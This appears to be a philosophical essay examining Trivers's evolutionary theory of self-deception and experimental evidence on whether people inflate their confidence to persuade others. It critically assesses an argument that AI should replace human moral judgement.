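# Can humans be truly self-compassionate, altruistic or rational if evolution made them deceive themselves?

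## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Self-deception is common. People remember quarrels in ways that flatter them, overrate their own work and give reasons for their choices that they found only afterwards. Philosophers have mostly asked how people can deceive themselves, while biologists have asked why natural selection would produce this habit when accurate beliefs seem so much more useful. The American evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers took up the biologists' question in the 1970s, as he recalled in Scientific American's *The Hidden Logic of Deception*. He proposed that people who deceive themselves find it easier to deceive others.

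A bleaker argument starts from this idea. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection favours whatever leads to more descendants. It favours true beliefs only where true beliefs help with that.
2. Among our ancestors, those who were unaware of some of their own motives left more descendants, so people today have minds of that kind.
3. Introspection, a person's looking into her own mind, therefore cannot reveal those motives.
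4. So people can never be truly rational, truly altruistic or truly self-compassionate.
5. An AI system has no such evolutionary history, so it is the better moral judge.

Different writers make different parts of this argument. Skeptic's *7 Ideas That Should Make You Distrust Your Own Mind* gives a popular version of steps 2 and 3, and warns that self-deception "does not stop running because you've read an article about it". In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues from evolution to morally superior machines. He goes well beyond step 5, because he thinks humans have a duty to build such machines and then bring about their own extinction. His argument differs somewhat from the one above because it relies less on hidden motives than on evolved preferences for kin, for one's own group and for mating, which he blames for child abuse, racism and rape. He also grants that people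 are "hardwired to be moral" as well as immoral, and that a moral machine would need sympathy, which intelligence alone does not provide.

Suppose a manager is writing up a successful project. The idea came out of talks with a colleague, but she remembers the important part as hers. If she names him as the source, he gets the credit and perhaps a promotion; otherwise, she gets the credit. She has an email in which he set out most of the idea. She remembers getting it but hasn't opened it since, and she sincerely believes that she is being fair. According to the argument above, her sincerity is no evidence that she is fair, introspection won't help her, and she should let an AI system decide.

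### Two large jumps

The argument moves from "people are often biased" in step 3 to "people can never be otherwise" in step 4. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, Trivers cites a survey in which 94% of professors put themselves in the top half of their profession. If they all meant the same thing by "top half", at least 44 in every hundred were wrong. This result about professors in general doesn't show whether any particular professor could have reached a better estimate by, say, asking her colleagues.

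Trivers's own case is evidence both for and against step 3. He describes himself as an unconscious petty thief of pens, matches and chalk. After at least 40 years of this, he was still unaware of it beforehand, during the act and immediately afterwards, which is vivid first-person evidence for step 3. But he did find out, because his pockets filled up. They gave him evidence, as the email does for the manager. He also almost never steals from an empty office, because there he sees his hand move towards the pen and stops himself. He calls the struggle with self-deception "usually a life-long enterprise", which doesn't mean it is hopeless. He does wonder how many of his selfish habits leave no such evidence, and I don't think an anecdote about chalk can answer that worry.

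The inference that people cannot see their biases from the inside has better support than the inference that they cannot find them at all. According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, "being biased and being unbiased feel the same", but people err in regular, predictable ways, so they can use research to learn where to look.

Step 5 infers that "AI is better" from step 4's claim that "humans are flawed", but flaws in humans are not evidence that AI lacks them. Today the AI in question would most likely be a large language model, a system that its makers train on vast amounts of text to produce text, and then train further to answer well. Such a system has no ancestors who competed for mates, which rules out one source of error but leaves the others open. Greater intelligence would not show that AI is better either. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, a set of nine studies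 with 3,895 participants, examines whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence, and treats that inference as an apparent misconception.

Step 5 is still understandably appealing. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) proposes that people may prefer an AI to a human for checking that others follow moral rules, because the AI seems to lack ulterior motives. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) links the influence of an AI's reasoned justifications on moral judgements to a similar impression, that the AI is purely cognitive and unbiased. Both findings concern people's impressions of AI and don't measure how well it judges.

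A better argument for handing decisions to machines relies on their performance rather than on human evolution. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases they should. By the reasoning she describes, people should drive less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Those statistics compare humans and machines directly, which an account of human evolution does not do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report's account of his views. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will, and said that AI should stay subject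 to democratic processes.

### Fitness, and two kinds of "why"

Step 1 depends on what biologists mean by success. An organism's inclusive fitness is its own reproductive success plus its effects on the reproductive success of its relatives, with each relative's share weighted by how closely the two are related. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours costly help to kin. In the simplified form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* gives, the condition is

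rb > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c the cost to the helper and r their relatedness. For full sisters r is one half. Selection can therefore favour a woman's giving up one child of her own if that lets her sister raise three more (½ × 3 is greater than 1), but not if it lets her sister raise only one more.

None of this describes the helper's motives. An ultimate explanation is an account of why selection favoured a trait, and a proximate explanation is an account of what drives the behaviour in the individual now. When a father gets up at night for a crying baby, the ultimate explanation is that parents who did so had more surviving children, and the proximate explanation may be simply that he wants the baby to stop hurting. Both can be true, and it would be a mistake to treat the ultimate explanation as his secret motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism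 has a parallel case about learning, in which a soldier may want to save others, and not to help himself, even if he would never have acquired that desire without some past link between saving others and his own welfare.

So even if kindness evolved because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, it doesn't follow that kind people are secretly seeking that benefit. Step 2 is the further claim that selection produced hidden motives that operate in people now, and it needs its own evidence.

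### What counts as deceiving oneself

Trivers defines self-deception as "active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind". The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen objects in *The Spandrels of Self-Deception* that this definition is both too broad and too narrow. Someone who thinks the water cooler is in the hall, when a colleague has just moved it, misrepresents reality but has not deceived herself. An abused wife who convinces herself that her husband will never hit her again seems self-deceived even if her belief turns out to be true because a truck kills him the next day.

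By Van Leeuwen's definition, a person deceives herself when a desire causes her to believe something contrary to what her usual standards, applied to the evidence she has, would lead her to think. His example is a husband whose wife stays out all night and is secretive about where she goes. Given the same evidence about another man's wife, he would conclude that she was having an affair. But he doesn't conclude this about his own wife, because he wants her to be faithful.

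Self-deception is forming or keeping a belief against one's own evidence because of what one wants. The manager fits this definition well because she remembers receiving her colleague's email, and she would probably have opened it before deciding if two strangers had brought her the same dispute. If the email had never reached her, she would merely be mistaken. She might also search her old notes for any hint that she had the idea earlier, while reading his email for gaps. This is motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion, and it is one way people come to deceive themselves.

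Self-deception looks paradoxical if we model it on lying to someone else. A liar knows a truth that the victim doesn't, so a person who lies to herself would have to believe and disbelieve the same thing, and carry out a plan to fool herself without noticing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) divides the replies into two groups. Some philosophers hold that self-deception is intentional, and either divide the mind into parts or spread the deception over time. For example, an official could forge his own diary and believe it a year later because he has forgotten the forgery. Others, including Alfred Mele, deny that self-deception has to be intentional. For Mele, it can be enough that a person's wishes bias how she treats the evidence and so lead her to a false belief that her evidence counts against.

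The choice between these accounts matters for step 3. Trivers pictures the true information as stored in the unconscious mind and the false information in the conscious mind. If he is right, the manager knows whose idea it was but can't consciously access that knowledge. On Mele's account, she need not have any unconscious knowledge of whose idea it was. She has treated the evidence in an email unfairly, and she can reread it.

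### Altruism, rationality and self-compassion

Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive fitness and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* stresses that it requires no conscious intention to help. Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake, not as a means to one's own. Either can occur without the other. A sterile worker ant that labours for the colony is a biological altruist, regardless of what, if anything, it thinks or feels. A manager who gives up credit because she cares about her colleague's career acts from psychological altruism, even if this doesn't change how many children either of them has.

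Psychological egoism is the thesis that every human motive ultimately aims at the person's own benefit. Some writers hold that the facts of evolution establish it, or something close to it. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the disagreement to how people use the word "altruism". The word "ultimate" causes similar confusion. Philosophers call a desire ultimate when a person wants something for its own sake, but biologists would count that desire as part of the proximate explanation of her behavior, because it is a fact about her present psychology.

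Rationality also comes in two kinds. Epistemic rationality means fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, and instrumental rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals. Van Leeuwen gives an example in which they conflict. A nervous quarterback has good reason to think his coach will be furious if he plays badly, but he knows that the thought will make him play worse, so he talks himself into believing the coach won't mind. This belief defies his evidence but may well help him win. In *Flat Earthers on a Cruise*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani takes a similar view of evolved reasoning in general. Drawing on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, he describes it as neither logical nor probabilistic but "good enough to keep us alive". But he ends by recommending a sceptical, self-critical rationalism that people have to learn.

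Self-compassion means responding kindly to one's own failures and pain, without denying or exaggerating them. Suppose the manager kept the credit and realises it a month later. She could deny the failure by telling herself that nobody was harmed, or exaggerate it by deciding that she has always been a fraud. Self-compassion would mean admitting what she did and treating herself as she would treat a friend who had done it. She could still write to the board to put it right. Because self-compassion requires seeing the failure accurately, self-deception threatens it as well as rationality.

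### Three readings of "truly"

Much of the force of step 4 comes from the word "truly", which can mean at least three things.

"Truly" can mean without any self-interest or error, which I'll call the purity reading. If the manager credits her colleague because he earned it, but is also pleased that her team will think her fair, she doesn't meet this standard. On this reading, step 4 is close to right about whole lives, since everyone sometimes has a selfish motive or makes a mistake, but we don't need evolutionary theory to know that. A single act may still be pure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a man too ill to use his theatre ticket who rings the box office so that someone else can have it. If he has no selfish motive, that is pure altruism, yet he gives up nothing by doing it, so it is strange to prize purity above all else. A driver who slows down near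 children partly for their sake and partly to avoid prosecution still acts altruistically in the ordinary sense.

"Truly" can also mean ultimately motivated by the right thing. In this sense, the manager is altruistic if she cares about her colleague's claim, or his good, for its own sake, even if she also enjoys the praise. She is rational if she opens the email to find out whose idea it was, and self-compassionate if she wants to be well and not just to look good in her own eyes. Whether people ever have such motives is a question for psychology. Steps 1 to 3 do not settle it, because selection can produce helpful people by producing people who really care.

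On the reliability reading, "truly" means good enough to rely on. This depends on how often the manager gets such decisions right, how bad her errors are, and whether she has habits that catch them, such as keeping dated notes or asking a third person who was in the room. Her inner purity hardly matters. Reliability comes in degrees and varies with the task, so "never" is an odd word to use about it.

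The argument depends on reading "truly" differently at different steps. Step 4 is most plausible if "truly" means "purely". Step 5 is about whom to trust, and we don't require a judge to be flawless before we trust them. An AI system that made one mistake would fail that standard too. To get from human self-deception to trust in AI, someone would have to show that the AI misjudges the relevant kind of case less often than people do after using whatever checks they have.

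## Why would evolution produce a mind that deceives itself?

Step 2 of the argument is the claim that ancestors who were unaware of some of their motives left more descendants than those who saw them clearly. This is surprising, since a mind that distorts what it perceives seems to lose the advantage of accurate senses. Eyes and ears give a fairly accurate picture of the world, presumably because animals with good senses found more food and escaped more predators. Trivers admits that explaining self-deception in an animal living alone looks "difficult, if not hopeless", and he looks for the benefit in dealings with others.

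### A lie that the liar believes

Trivers first published the idea in 1976, in one sentence of his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often deceive one another, selection will favour those that spot deception. It will then also favour deceivers that don't give themselves away, which they can manage by "rendering some facts and motives unconscious so as not to betray" the deception. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes the sentence with great admiration at the start of *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), a commentary that goes on to criticise how others have used it.

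In his 2000 paper, Trivers imagines lying to someone's face about something she cares about. She can look for signs of the stress of lying in his eyes, his voice and, if she can reach them, his sweaty palms. A speaker who doesn't know that what he says is false won't show these signs.

Von Hippel and Trivers gave the fullest version in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They added that lying takes mental effort, because a liar has to keep an invented story straight while holding back the true one, and that believing the story removes this effort. They also argued that people who catch a self-deceiver may punish him less, and that inflated confidence brings social advantages even when nobody is telling a particular lie. Because people lie often, even a small benefit each time could add up. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015) cites a diary study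 in which participants reported lying once or twice a day.

The argument so far is about what would have been useful. Experiments can test whether self-deceivers really are more persuasive. In *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people.

### Five situations

Trivers lists five situations in which self-deception should help people deceive others. The simplest is denying an ongoing deception, where a liar who believes the lie doesn't give it away with sweaty palms.

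Unconscious selfish routines are harder to spot, because the person's main activity is honest. Trivers uses himself as an example, since he pockets chalk while giving sincere lectures. He thinks being unaware of the theft helps him, because he can be honestly surprised if anyone challenges him and the theft doesn't interrupt what he is saying. But the habit often works against him. He steals his own chalk in the middle of lectures and has none left to write with, and he once took a Jamaican school principal's whole set of keys from the desk between them. He reports that the habit misfires more and more. This makes it weak evidence of an adaptation for acquiring useful things, though adaptations do misfire. Trivers suspects that he also takes other academics' ideas unconsciously. The manager who remembers her colleague's idea as hers may be running the same routine.

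The third situation is self-promotion. People present themselves as "beneffective", a word the psychologist Anthony Greenwald coined for someone who does good effectively. Trivers cites a survey in which 80% of American high-school seniors rated their leadership ability above average. He also says that people describe their successes in the active voice and their failures in the passive.

People also build biased social theories. A husband and wife may each believe that they are a long-suffering altruist and that the other is hopelessly selfish. Such theories draw on so many half-remembered facts that contradictions are hard to find.

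Finally, people give false accounts of their own intentions. Trivers sometimes wants to visit a distant place but can't justify the time and expense. He then eagerly accepts a chance to go somewhere near it, and thinks of the short extra trip only after he arrives. If anyone had asked him earlier, he could have said sincerely that he had no such plan.

The evidence is weaker in this last case than for self-promotion, where researchers can compare a person's opinion of her leadership with her colleagues' opinions. A traveller who thinks of the extra trip on arrival may have had a hidden motive, or he may have thought of it simply because he was now close by. We can't tell which from one journey. A hidden motive would be more likely if he kept accepting dull invitations near places he wanted to see and refusing equally dull ones elsewhere.

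### A mind in parts

Trivers's account requires a person to keep a fact from himself. In *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*, the psychologist Robert Kurzban explains how this could happen without one part of the mind deliberately lying to another. He describes the mind as a collection of modules, specialised processes that share only some of their information. For example, the process that guides a hand towards a pen need not share information with the process that produces speech.

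In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson describe how some people with damage to the visual cortex insist that they can't see, yet do better than chance when made to guess what is on a card. Some part of their brain has information that the part responsible for speech lacks. This division could also limit the harm from self-deception, since accurate beliefs could still guide people's actions while they express flattering ones in conversation.

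Trivers adds that the mind has plenty of time to edit an experience before it becomes conscious. A nerve signal reaches the brain in about 20 milliseconds but, according to research he cites, takes about 500 to register in consciousness, and events during that gap can alter what the person experiences. The delay makes self-serving editing possible but isn't evidence that it happens. Trivers also proposes sources of inner conflict that don't involve lying. A child shares only half its genes with each parent, so what is best for the parent isn't always best for the child, and a parental voice the child has absorbed may favor the parent's interests. Van Leeuwen objects that someone in this position is conflicted, not self-deceived.

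Simler and Hanson argue that the most important thing people hide from themselves is their motives. Many social rules depend on intention. Being nice, for example, is acceptable unless the aim is to gain favour, which makes it flattery. It is hard to accuse someone of flattery if she doesn't know that she wants the favour. Simler and Hanson therefore expect people to act on selfish motives and explain their actions with better ones, and they apply this idea to much of public life, including charity.

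They trace the logic to the economist Thomas Schelling. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by pulling off her steering wheel and waving it at her opponent, but only because he sees that she can't steer. In the same way, a false belief helps its holder only through its effect on other people. As Kurzban puts it, "Ignorance is at its most useful when it is most public." Fooling yourself about an approaching hurricane would be pointless, because your belief can't affect the hurricane.

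Simler and Hanson's most striking evidence that people invent motives comes from the neuroscientists Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, who studied patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. They showed a snowy field to one patient's right hemisphere and a chicken to his left, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. His left hemisphere controlled his speech but had not seen the snow, and he explained, as plain fact, that shovels are for cleaning out the chicken coop. Simler and Hanson warn against generalising too quickly from damaged brains. The case also poses a difficulty for their thesis, because the patient had no selfish reason to prefer chickens to snow. His answer shows a mind filling a gap in its knowledge rather than hiding something shameful.

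Simler and Hanson come close to step 4 when they summarise Schelling, Trivers and Kurzban as concluding that humans "must self-deceive", because people who don't will do worse than people who do. But this disadvantage doesn't make honesty impossible, since a negotiator can lose some bargains to self-deceived rivals and still be honest. Simler and Hanson themselves say that people are not "entirely or irredeemably selfish and self-deceived".

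### When would believing the lie pay?

A small model shows how much the theory requires. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a lie brings a gain B if listeners believe it and a cost D if they catch it, and that they catch a conscious liar with probability p1. On average, the lie is worth

(1 − p1)B − p1D

Believing the lie lowers the chance of being caught to p2. It also adds a cost C, the average harm from acting on a false belief. The self-deceived liar therefore gets

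(1 − p2)B − p2D − C

Self-deception beats conscious lying when the second amount is larger than the first, which simplifies to

(p1 − p2)(B + D) > C

B and D appear together because an undetected lie both earns the gain and avoids the penalty. Suppose the gain B is 10, the penalty D is 20, and the chance of detection is 0.3 for a conscious lie (p1) and 0.2 for a self-deceived one (p2). The conscious lie is then worth 7 − 6 = 1, and the self-deceived lie is worth 8 − 4 = 4, before subtracting C. Self-deception is therefore the better strategy only if C is under 3. If listeners also punish a sincere speaker less, with a penalty of 15 instead of 20, the limit rises to 4.

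Self-deception helps a liar only if it makes her less likely to get caught. If she can already lie just as well consciously, any harm it does her makes it a mistake. Van Leeuwen uses this possibility against Trivers. If our ancestors varied a great deal, some would have been good liars who didn't fool themselves, as many people are now, and selection should have favored them. If our ancestors varied little, it is hard to see how selection could have produced self-deception so well suited to useful lies. Trivers could answer that people also get better at detecting lies, so skilled conscious lying doesn't stay safe for long. Neither argument settles whether that happened among our ancestors, which is an empirical question.

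Van Leeuwen's best example is an early human who knows there is food by the river. Someone asks him about it, but he wants to keep it all. Suppose the food is worth 20. If he tells the truth, he shares it and gets 10. If he lies and the other person believes him, he gets 20, so B is 10 as before. But if he has convinced himself there is no food, he doesn't go back for it. He loses 20 in the eight out of ten cases where the lie works, so C is 16, which is more than five times the limit, and he would have done far better to share.

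The theory still works in this case if the false belief is brief. If he loses sight of the truth during the conversation, then with these numbers he must recover it by mealtime more than 81% of the time to benefit from self-deception. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* (2019) proposes roughly this kind of mechanism, in which conscious memory is impaired only temporarily. The self-deceiver can still sincerely try to recall what happened, but true memories that would normally come to mind unprompted do so less often. Van Leeuwen replies that such precisely timed forgetting sounds very unlike the self-deception people actually encounter. A husband who refuses to see his wife's affair, for example, doesn't usually become aware of it again a few hours later.

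The theory is easier to defend for beliefs that do their holder little harm. The manager can believe for years that the idea was hers and suffer only modestly, perhaps by taking on the next project without her colleague's help. She also gains whenever she tells the story. Beliefs about one's own fairness, talent and motives often look like this, which fits Simler and Hanson's emphasis on motives. The theory is harder to defend for beliefs about health. Simler and Hanson cite a study in which the patients with the worst cholesterol results were the most likely to misremember them months later, and remembered them as better than they were. They suggest that people benefit when others think they are healthy. But few people ask about a neighbour's cholesterol, and forgetting a bad result could mean going without treatment.

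### Do illusions help by keeping people hopeful?

Trivers also suggested that seeing past setbacks as blessings and the future as bright might help people even without an audience, though he wondered whether this was self-deception or "merely optimism in the service of reproductive success". He drew on the work of the psychologist Shelley Taylor, who found that people with a healthy mood tend to hold overly favourable beliefs about their situation, while depressed people judge theirs more accurately.

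Pinker thinks self-deception cannot have evolved to motivate people. Suppose a man checks his thermometer every day and ends up dressing too warmly. He could alter the thermometer to read 5°F too high. He would then dress correctly, but on a freezing night it would read 35°F when the temperature was 30°F, and he would leave his plants outside to die. He should instead change his rule about when to put on a sweater. Optimism raises the same problem. If a venture with a 35% chance of success is worth trying, a person might try it because she falsely believes the chance is 70%, or because she acts on any chance above 30%. The lower threshold gets her to act without a false belief that could mislead her elsewhere. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* similarly argues that if motivation were the goal, people could simply have evolved more of it.

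This is a strong argument about good design but a weaker one about evolutionary history, because selection works only on the variants that arise, and a false belief might have arisen first. Pinker anticipates this objection and replies that anyone who gives up good design as a standard can explain whatever people do by asserting that it had to be so.

Van Leeuwen also doubts Taylor's reading of her data. He thinks good mood probably causes the flattering beliefs, rather than the reverse. A cheerful woman who is told that she is only an average driver will be disappointed for a while, but she will probably stay cheerful. He offers this as a plausible observation, not a measurement, so it shows only that the direction of cause is open. If he is right, people could give up many of their illusions without the lasting drop in mood that Taylor's reading implies.

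### Does the truth have to be stored somewhere?

Pinker accepts Trivers's explanation where there is an audience to fool. But he wants to keep the term "self-deception" for minds that hold both an accurate and a false representation of the same fact, where the part with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. Otherwise there is only error or bias, as with an inaccurate thermostat. If someone thinks she is better-looking than she is, psychologists need evidence that her brain also holds an accurate picture of her face before they call her self-deceived. Trivers points to experiments by Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, in which people sometimes denied that a recorded voice was theirs while their skin reacted as it does to their own voice. That is evidence that people can hold both representations of a voice, but it may not extend to motives or looks.

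von Hippel and Trivers answered their critics in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011), and held that double storage isn't necessary. People can deceive others by leaving out part of the truth, and they can deceive themselves by not collecting it. If the manager stops searching her files as soon as she finds an early note of her own, there may be no accurate memory of who had the idea first for her to hide. This brings the theory close to Mele's account, on which biased handling of evidence is enough.

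The reply makes the theory more realistic, but it covers cases where no truth is stored, and a stored truth can keep C low by guiding action. If the man by the river never looked, he has no stored knowledge of the food to send him back for it. So the wider version of the theory works best where the person can do without the truth, and it gives less help in explaining dangerous self-deceptions, such as a gambler's belief that he has no problem.

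In *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, Krstić (2025) argues that people deceive themselves when they behave in a way whose function is to mislead and this behaviour helps to mislead them, even if they don't intend it to. He objects that Mele's approach counts some honest mistakes as self-deception. In Mele's standard example, Sid is fond of Roz and reads her refusals to date him as playing hard to get. For Krstić, as the case stands, Sid's wish explains why he misreads the evidence but doesn't make his mistake self-deception. Sid is like a man who shoots his neighbour's donkey in the belief that it is his own.

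On Krstić's view, whether a bias counts as self-deception depends on its function. If Trivers is right that selection favoured some biases because they mislead, those biases qualify. A bias that exists only as a side effect of other abilities would have to get its function another way, such as through learning. A boy might find that excuses he half believes get him out of trouble, and keep making them for that reason.

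### Self-deception as a by-product

Van Leeuwen thinks the capacity for self-deception is such a side effect. He calls it a spandrel, after the triangular surfaces that form whenever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin used spandrels to illustrate traits that selection never favoured for their own sake. The human chin is a common example.

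He describes a man called Bob whose girlfriend is about to leave him. The signs make Bob uncomfortable, so his attention drifts to the few hints that all is well, and he ends up believing what he wants to believe. An aversion to discomfort and an ability to attend to some evidence and ignore the rest are enough to produce this, without a special mechanism for deception. Both are useful for other reasons.

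Van Leeuwen adds three more ingredients. Beliefs have inertia, since a person who revised everything whenever she met a fact that didn't fit would never settle on anything. People also prefer simpler overall views, so a voter may reject reports of a favourite politician's corruption because accepting them would complicate many of his other beliefs. Finally, people know that believing something sometimes helps make it true. For example, someone may have to believe she can jump a ditch in order to jump it. They then misapply this to things like lottery tickets, where confidence can't affect the result. Van Leeuwen found experimental support for four of the five ingredients, but none for the preference for simplicity.

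The account explains cases that Trivers's theory has trouble explaining. The nervous quarterback who persuades himself that his coach won't be angry has no interest in persuading anyone else, and might even prefer others to fear the coach's anger and pity him. A poor driver who thinks he drives well may be the only person who believes it. Van Leeuwen acknowledges that Trivers could reply that an adaptation needn't succeed every time, but thinks the failures are too common for that reply to be convincing. He also suggests that trying to deceive others sometimes causes self-deception, the reverse of what Trivers proposed. For example, a person who gathers one-sided evidence to deceive others may end up convincing himself.

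Van Leeuwen calls his view a conjecture and allows that self-deception may have begun as a by-product, then persisted because it was sometimes useful. That compromise seems the most reasonable position. The by-product view explains how people can deceive themselves about almost anything, from their hairlines to global warming, and Trivers's theory may explain why self-deception so often produces flattering beliefs about oneself.

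### Could people do less of it?

If the by-product account is right, selection could hardly have removed the capacity for self-deception without damaging attention and stable belief. That limits what evolution could do to a population, but one person can still catch a particular false belief. The account also suggests which beliefs to check. Van Leeuwen expects many people to deceive themselves about old, central beliefs that much else depends on, such as a spouse's fidelity, but few to do so about whether their socks are yellow.

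Trivers's theory is more discouraging about introspection, because it implies that some of what people miss is hidden for a reason. His 40 years of pilfering fit this. But the theory also implies that self-deception depends on its benefits. If the manager's colleagues keep dated notes, her sincerity no longer lowers her chance of being caught, so in the model p2 rises to p1 and the advantage disappears. Her mind may not adjust at once, since evolved tendencies reflect what helped in the past. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* found that people's inflated opinions of their ability shrank only gradually after repeated evidence of their true ability, and came back when they had a new chance to cheat.

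The accounts also differ about what would help the manager. If she has the truth stored away, a direct question from someone she can't easily fool might bring it out, but if she has only avoided the evidence, showing it to her is more useful than questioning her. On Krstić's account, she also can't rely on checking whether she meant to mislead anyone, because she may not have. She could let her colleague read the draft before it goes to the board, since he has no wish to overlook his own email.

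## Do people deceive themselves in order to persuade others?

If Trivers is right, people should become more confident of their own merits when they stand to gain by convincing someone else, and that confidence should help them do it. Lamba and Nityananda tested only the second prediction, with 73 first-year students in tutorial groups of about eight at two London universities. After the first tutorial, each student privately predicted everyone's grade and rank on the next assignment, including her own, and earned £1 for each correct prediction. Students who rated themselves higher than their results justified also got higher ratings from their peers. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of actual results, was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks. Six weeks later, when the students knew each other better, it was 0.40 and 0.47.

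These correlations don't show that confidence caused the high ratings. Being talkative, for example, might lead a student both to think well of herself and to impress her classmates. The measure also counts every wrong guess as self-deception, but the students' predictions of their own grades bore almost no relation to their actual grades, so many may have been guessing honestly. Peers also underrated the students who underrated themselves, which is hard to see as a benefit of self-deception.

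### A paid chance to persuade

Schwardmann and van der Weele ran an experiment to find out what causes what (*Deception and Self-Deception*, 2019). In a Munich laboratory, 288 people spent ten minutes on 15 pattern puzzles like those in intelligence tests. The researchers put them in anonymous groups of four, then told half of the participants, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well. The other half, the control group, did not yet know about the meetings.

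Each participant then privately estimated her chance of being among the top two in her group. A public boast may be a deliberate tactic, so the researchers paid people to report what they really believed. In effect, each participant chose between winning €3 if she was in the top two and winning €3 with some known probability. If she thought her chance was 60% but reported 80%, she would sometimes end up betting on her test score when she could have had a lottery with a 70% chance, which she would consider the better bet.

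Contestants put their chances of coming in the top two of their group of four at 62.0% on average, and the control group put theirs at 57.8%. Accurate beliefs would average 50%, so both groups were overconfident. Most of the contestants' overconfidence was also present in the control group, who had nobody to persuade. The 4.2-point difference between the groups is 0.23 standard deviations and barely significant (P = 0.049).

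The result is no longer statistically significant without one member of the control group, who estimated only a 5% chance of being in the top two. Schwardmann and van der Weele see no clear reason to exclude this person, who was indeed outside the top two, since their theory predicts more such realism when people have nothing to gain from confidence. Excluding this person hardly changes the estimated gap, which would still be about 3.8 points, but the result was too close to the significance threshold to be strong evidence on its own.

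The repeat gave firmer evidence. Among 400 more people, those who expected to persuade someone averaged 60.8% and the control group 54.4%, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations (P = 0.006). The same two researchers ran the repeat with volunteers from the same Munich pool, so it isn't an independent replication. The researchers also looked for signs of other motives, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying or to look consistent to the experimenter, and found none.

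An average gap of four points could mean that every contestant moved by four points, or that one in five moved by twenty and the rest didn't move at all. The manager may grow surer that the idea was hers once she learns that she will present the project to the board, but she can't tell from these results whether she is one of the people affected.

### Does confidence persuade?

Before the meetings, the researchers randomly varied the contestants' confidence. A computer drew a ball for each contestant from an urn, which held 15 black balls and 5 red ones if the contestant was in the top two, and 5 black and 15 red otherwise. Contestants knew these proportions, so a black ball was good news, but on average one draw in four was misleading. If two contestants both missed the top two and only one drew a black ball, that one would be more confident because of luck, not charm or ability.

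Each contestant then met four employers from the former control group and told each of them in one sentence how likely she was to be in the top two. The employers made their own estimates and earned money for accuracy. Among contestants with the same actual standing, a black ball raised the employers' estimates by 5.7 points. Given how far the balls had moved contestants' beliefs, each extra point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57, P = 0.012). The effect was still 0.29 points after controlling for the percentage the contestant stated, so employers seem to have also picked up something from her face, voice or manner.

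This is a modest advantage. At that rate, the four to six points of belief that people gained from expecting to persuade someone would raise their evaluations by one or two points, though such gains could add up. A bigger problem is that the balls gave contestants evidence, and believing evidence isn't self-deception. The experiment shows that confidence persuades, but confidence that people have talked themselves into may not persuade as well.

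If sincere belief hides the signs of lying, as Trivers claims, it should matter more when listeners are good at spotting those signs. In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute tutorial on signs such as fidgeting and fast breathing. In these sessions the estimated effect of belief turned negative, at −0.25 points of evaluation per point of belief, but was not significant (P = 0.16). Taken at face value, this result suggests that trained employers ignored confidence and recognised real ability. But very few contestants in these sessions happened to draw a misleading ball, which made confidence and ability hard to tell apart. Schwardmann and van der Weele report the numbers only for transparency. The experiment therefore left the most distinctive part of Trivers's theory untested.

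### Choosing what to find out

People might raise their confidence by choosing which evidence to look at. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) gave 600 Americans a 30-question general-knowledge test online. Half then wrote an essay to persuade reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own performance, with money at stake for accuracy. The other half made the estimate first. Both groups overrated their rank, but those who wrote the essay first thought they had beaten 72.9% of the other participants, compared with 69.8% for those who estimated first.

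Both groups underestimated their scores on average. People who made the estimate before writing the persuasive essay guessed 1.42 questions too low, and people who wrote the essay first guessed 0.60 too low. Trying to persuade others raised people's estimates, as the theory predicts, but it also brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

Before starting on either task, a third of the participants could check ten answers of their choice. Those about to write the essay had got 79.7% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67.4% for those about to make the estimate. The essay writers' choices were almost perfectly representative of their results on the whole test. The gap arose because those making the estimate, who wanted to be accurate, checked harder questions. But when Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in an Australian laboratory, the essay writers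 did favour questions they had got right, scoring 11.9 points better on the questions they picked than on the whole test.

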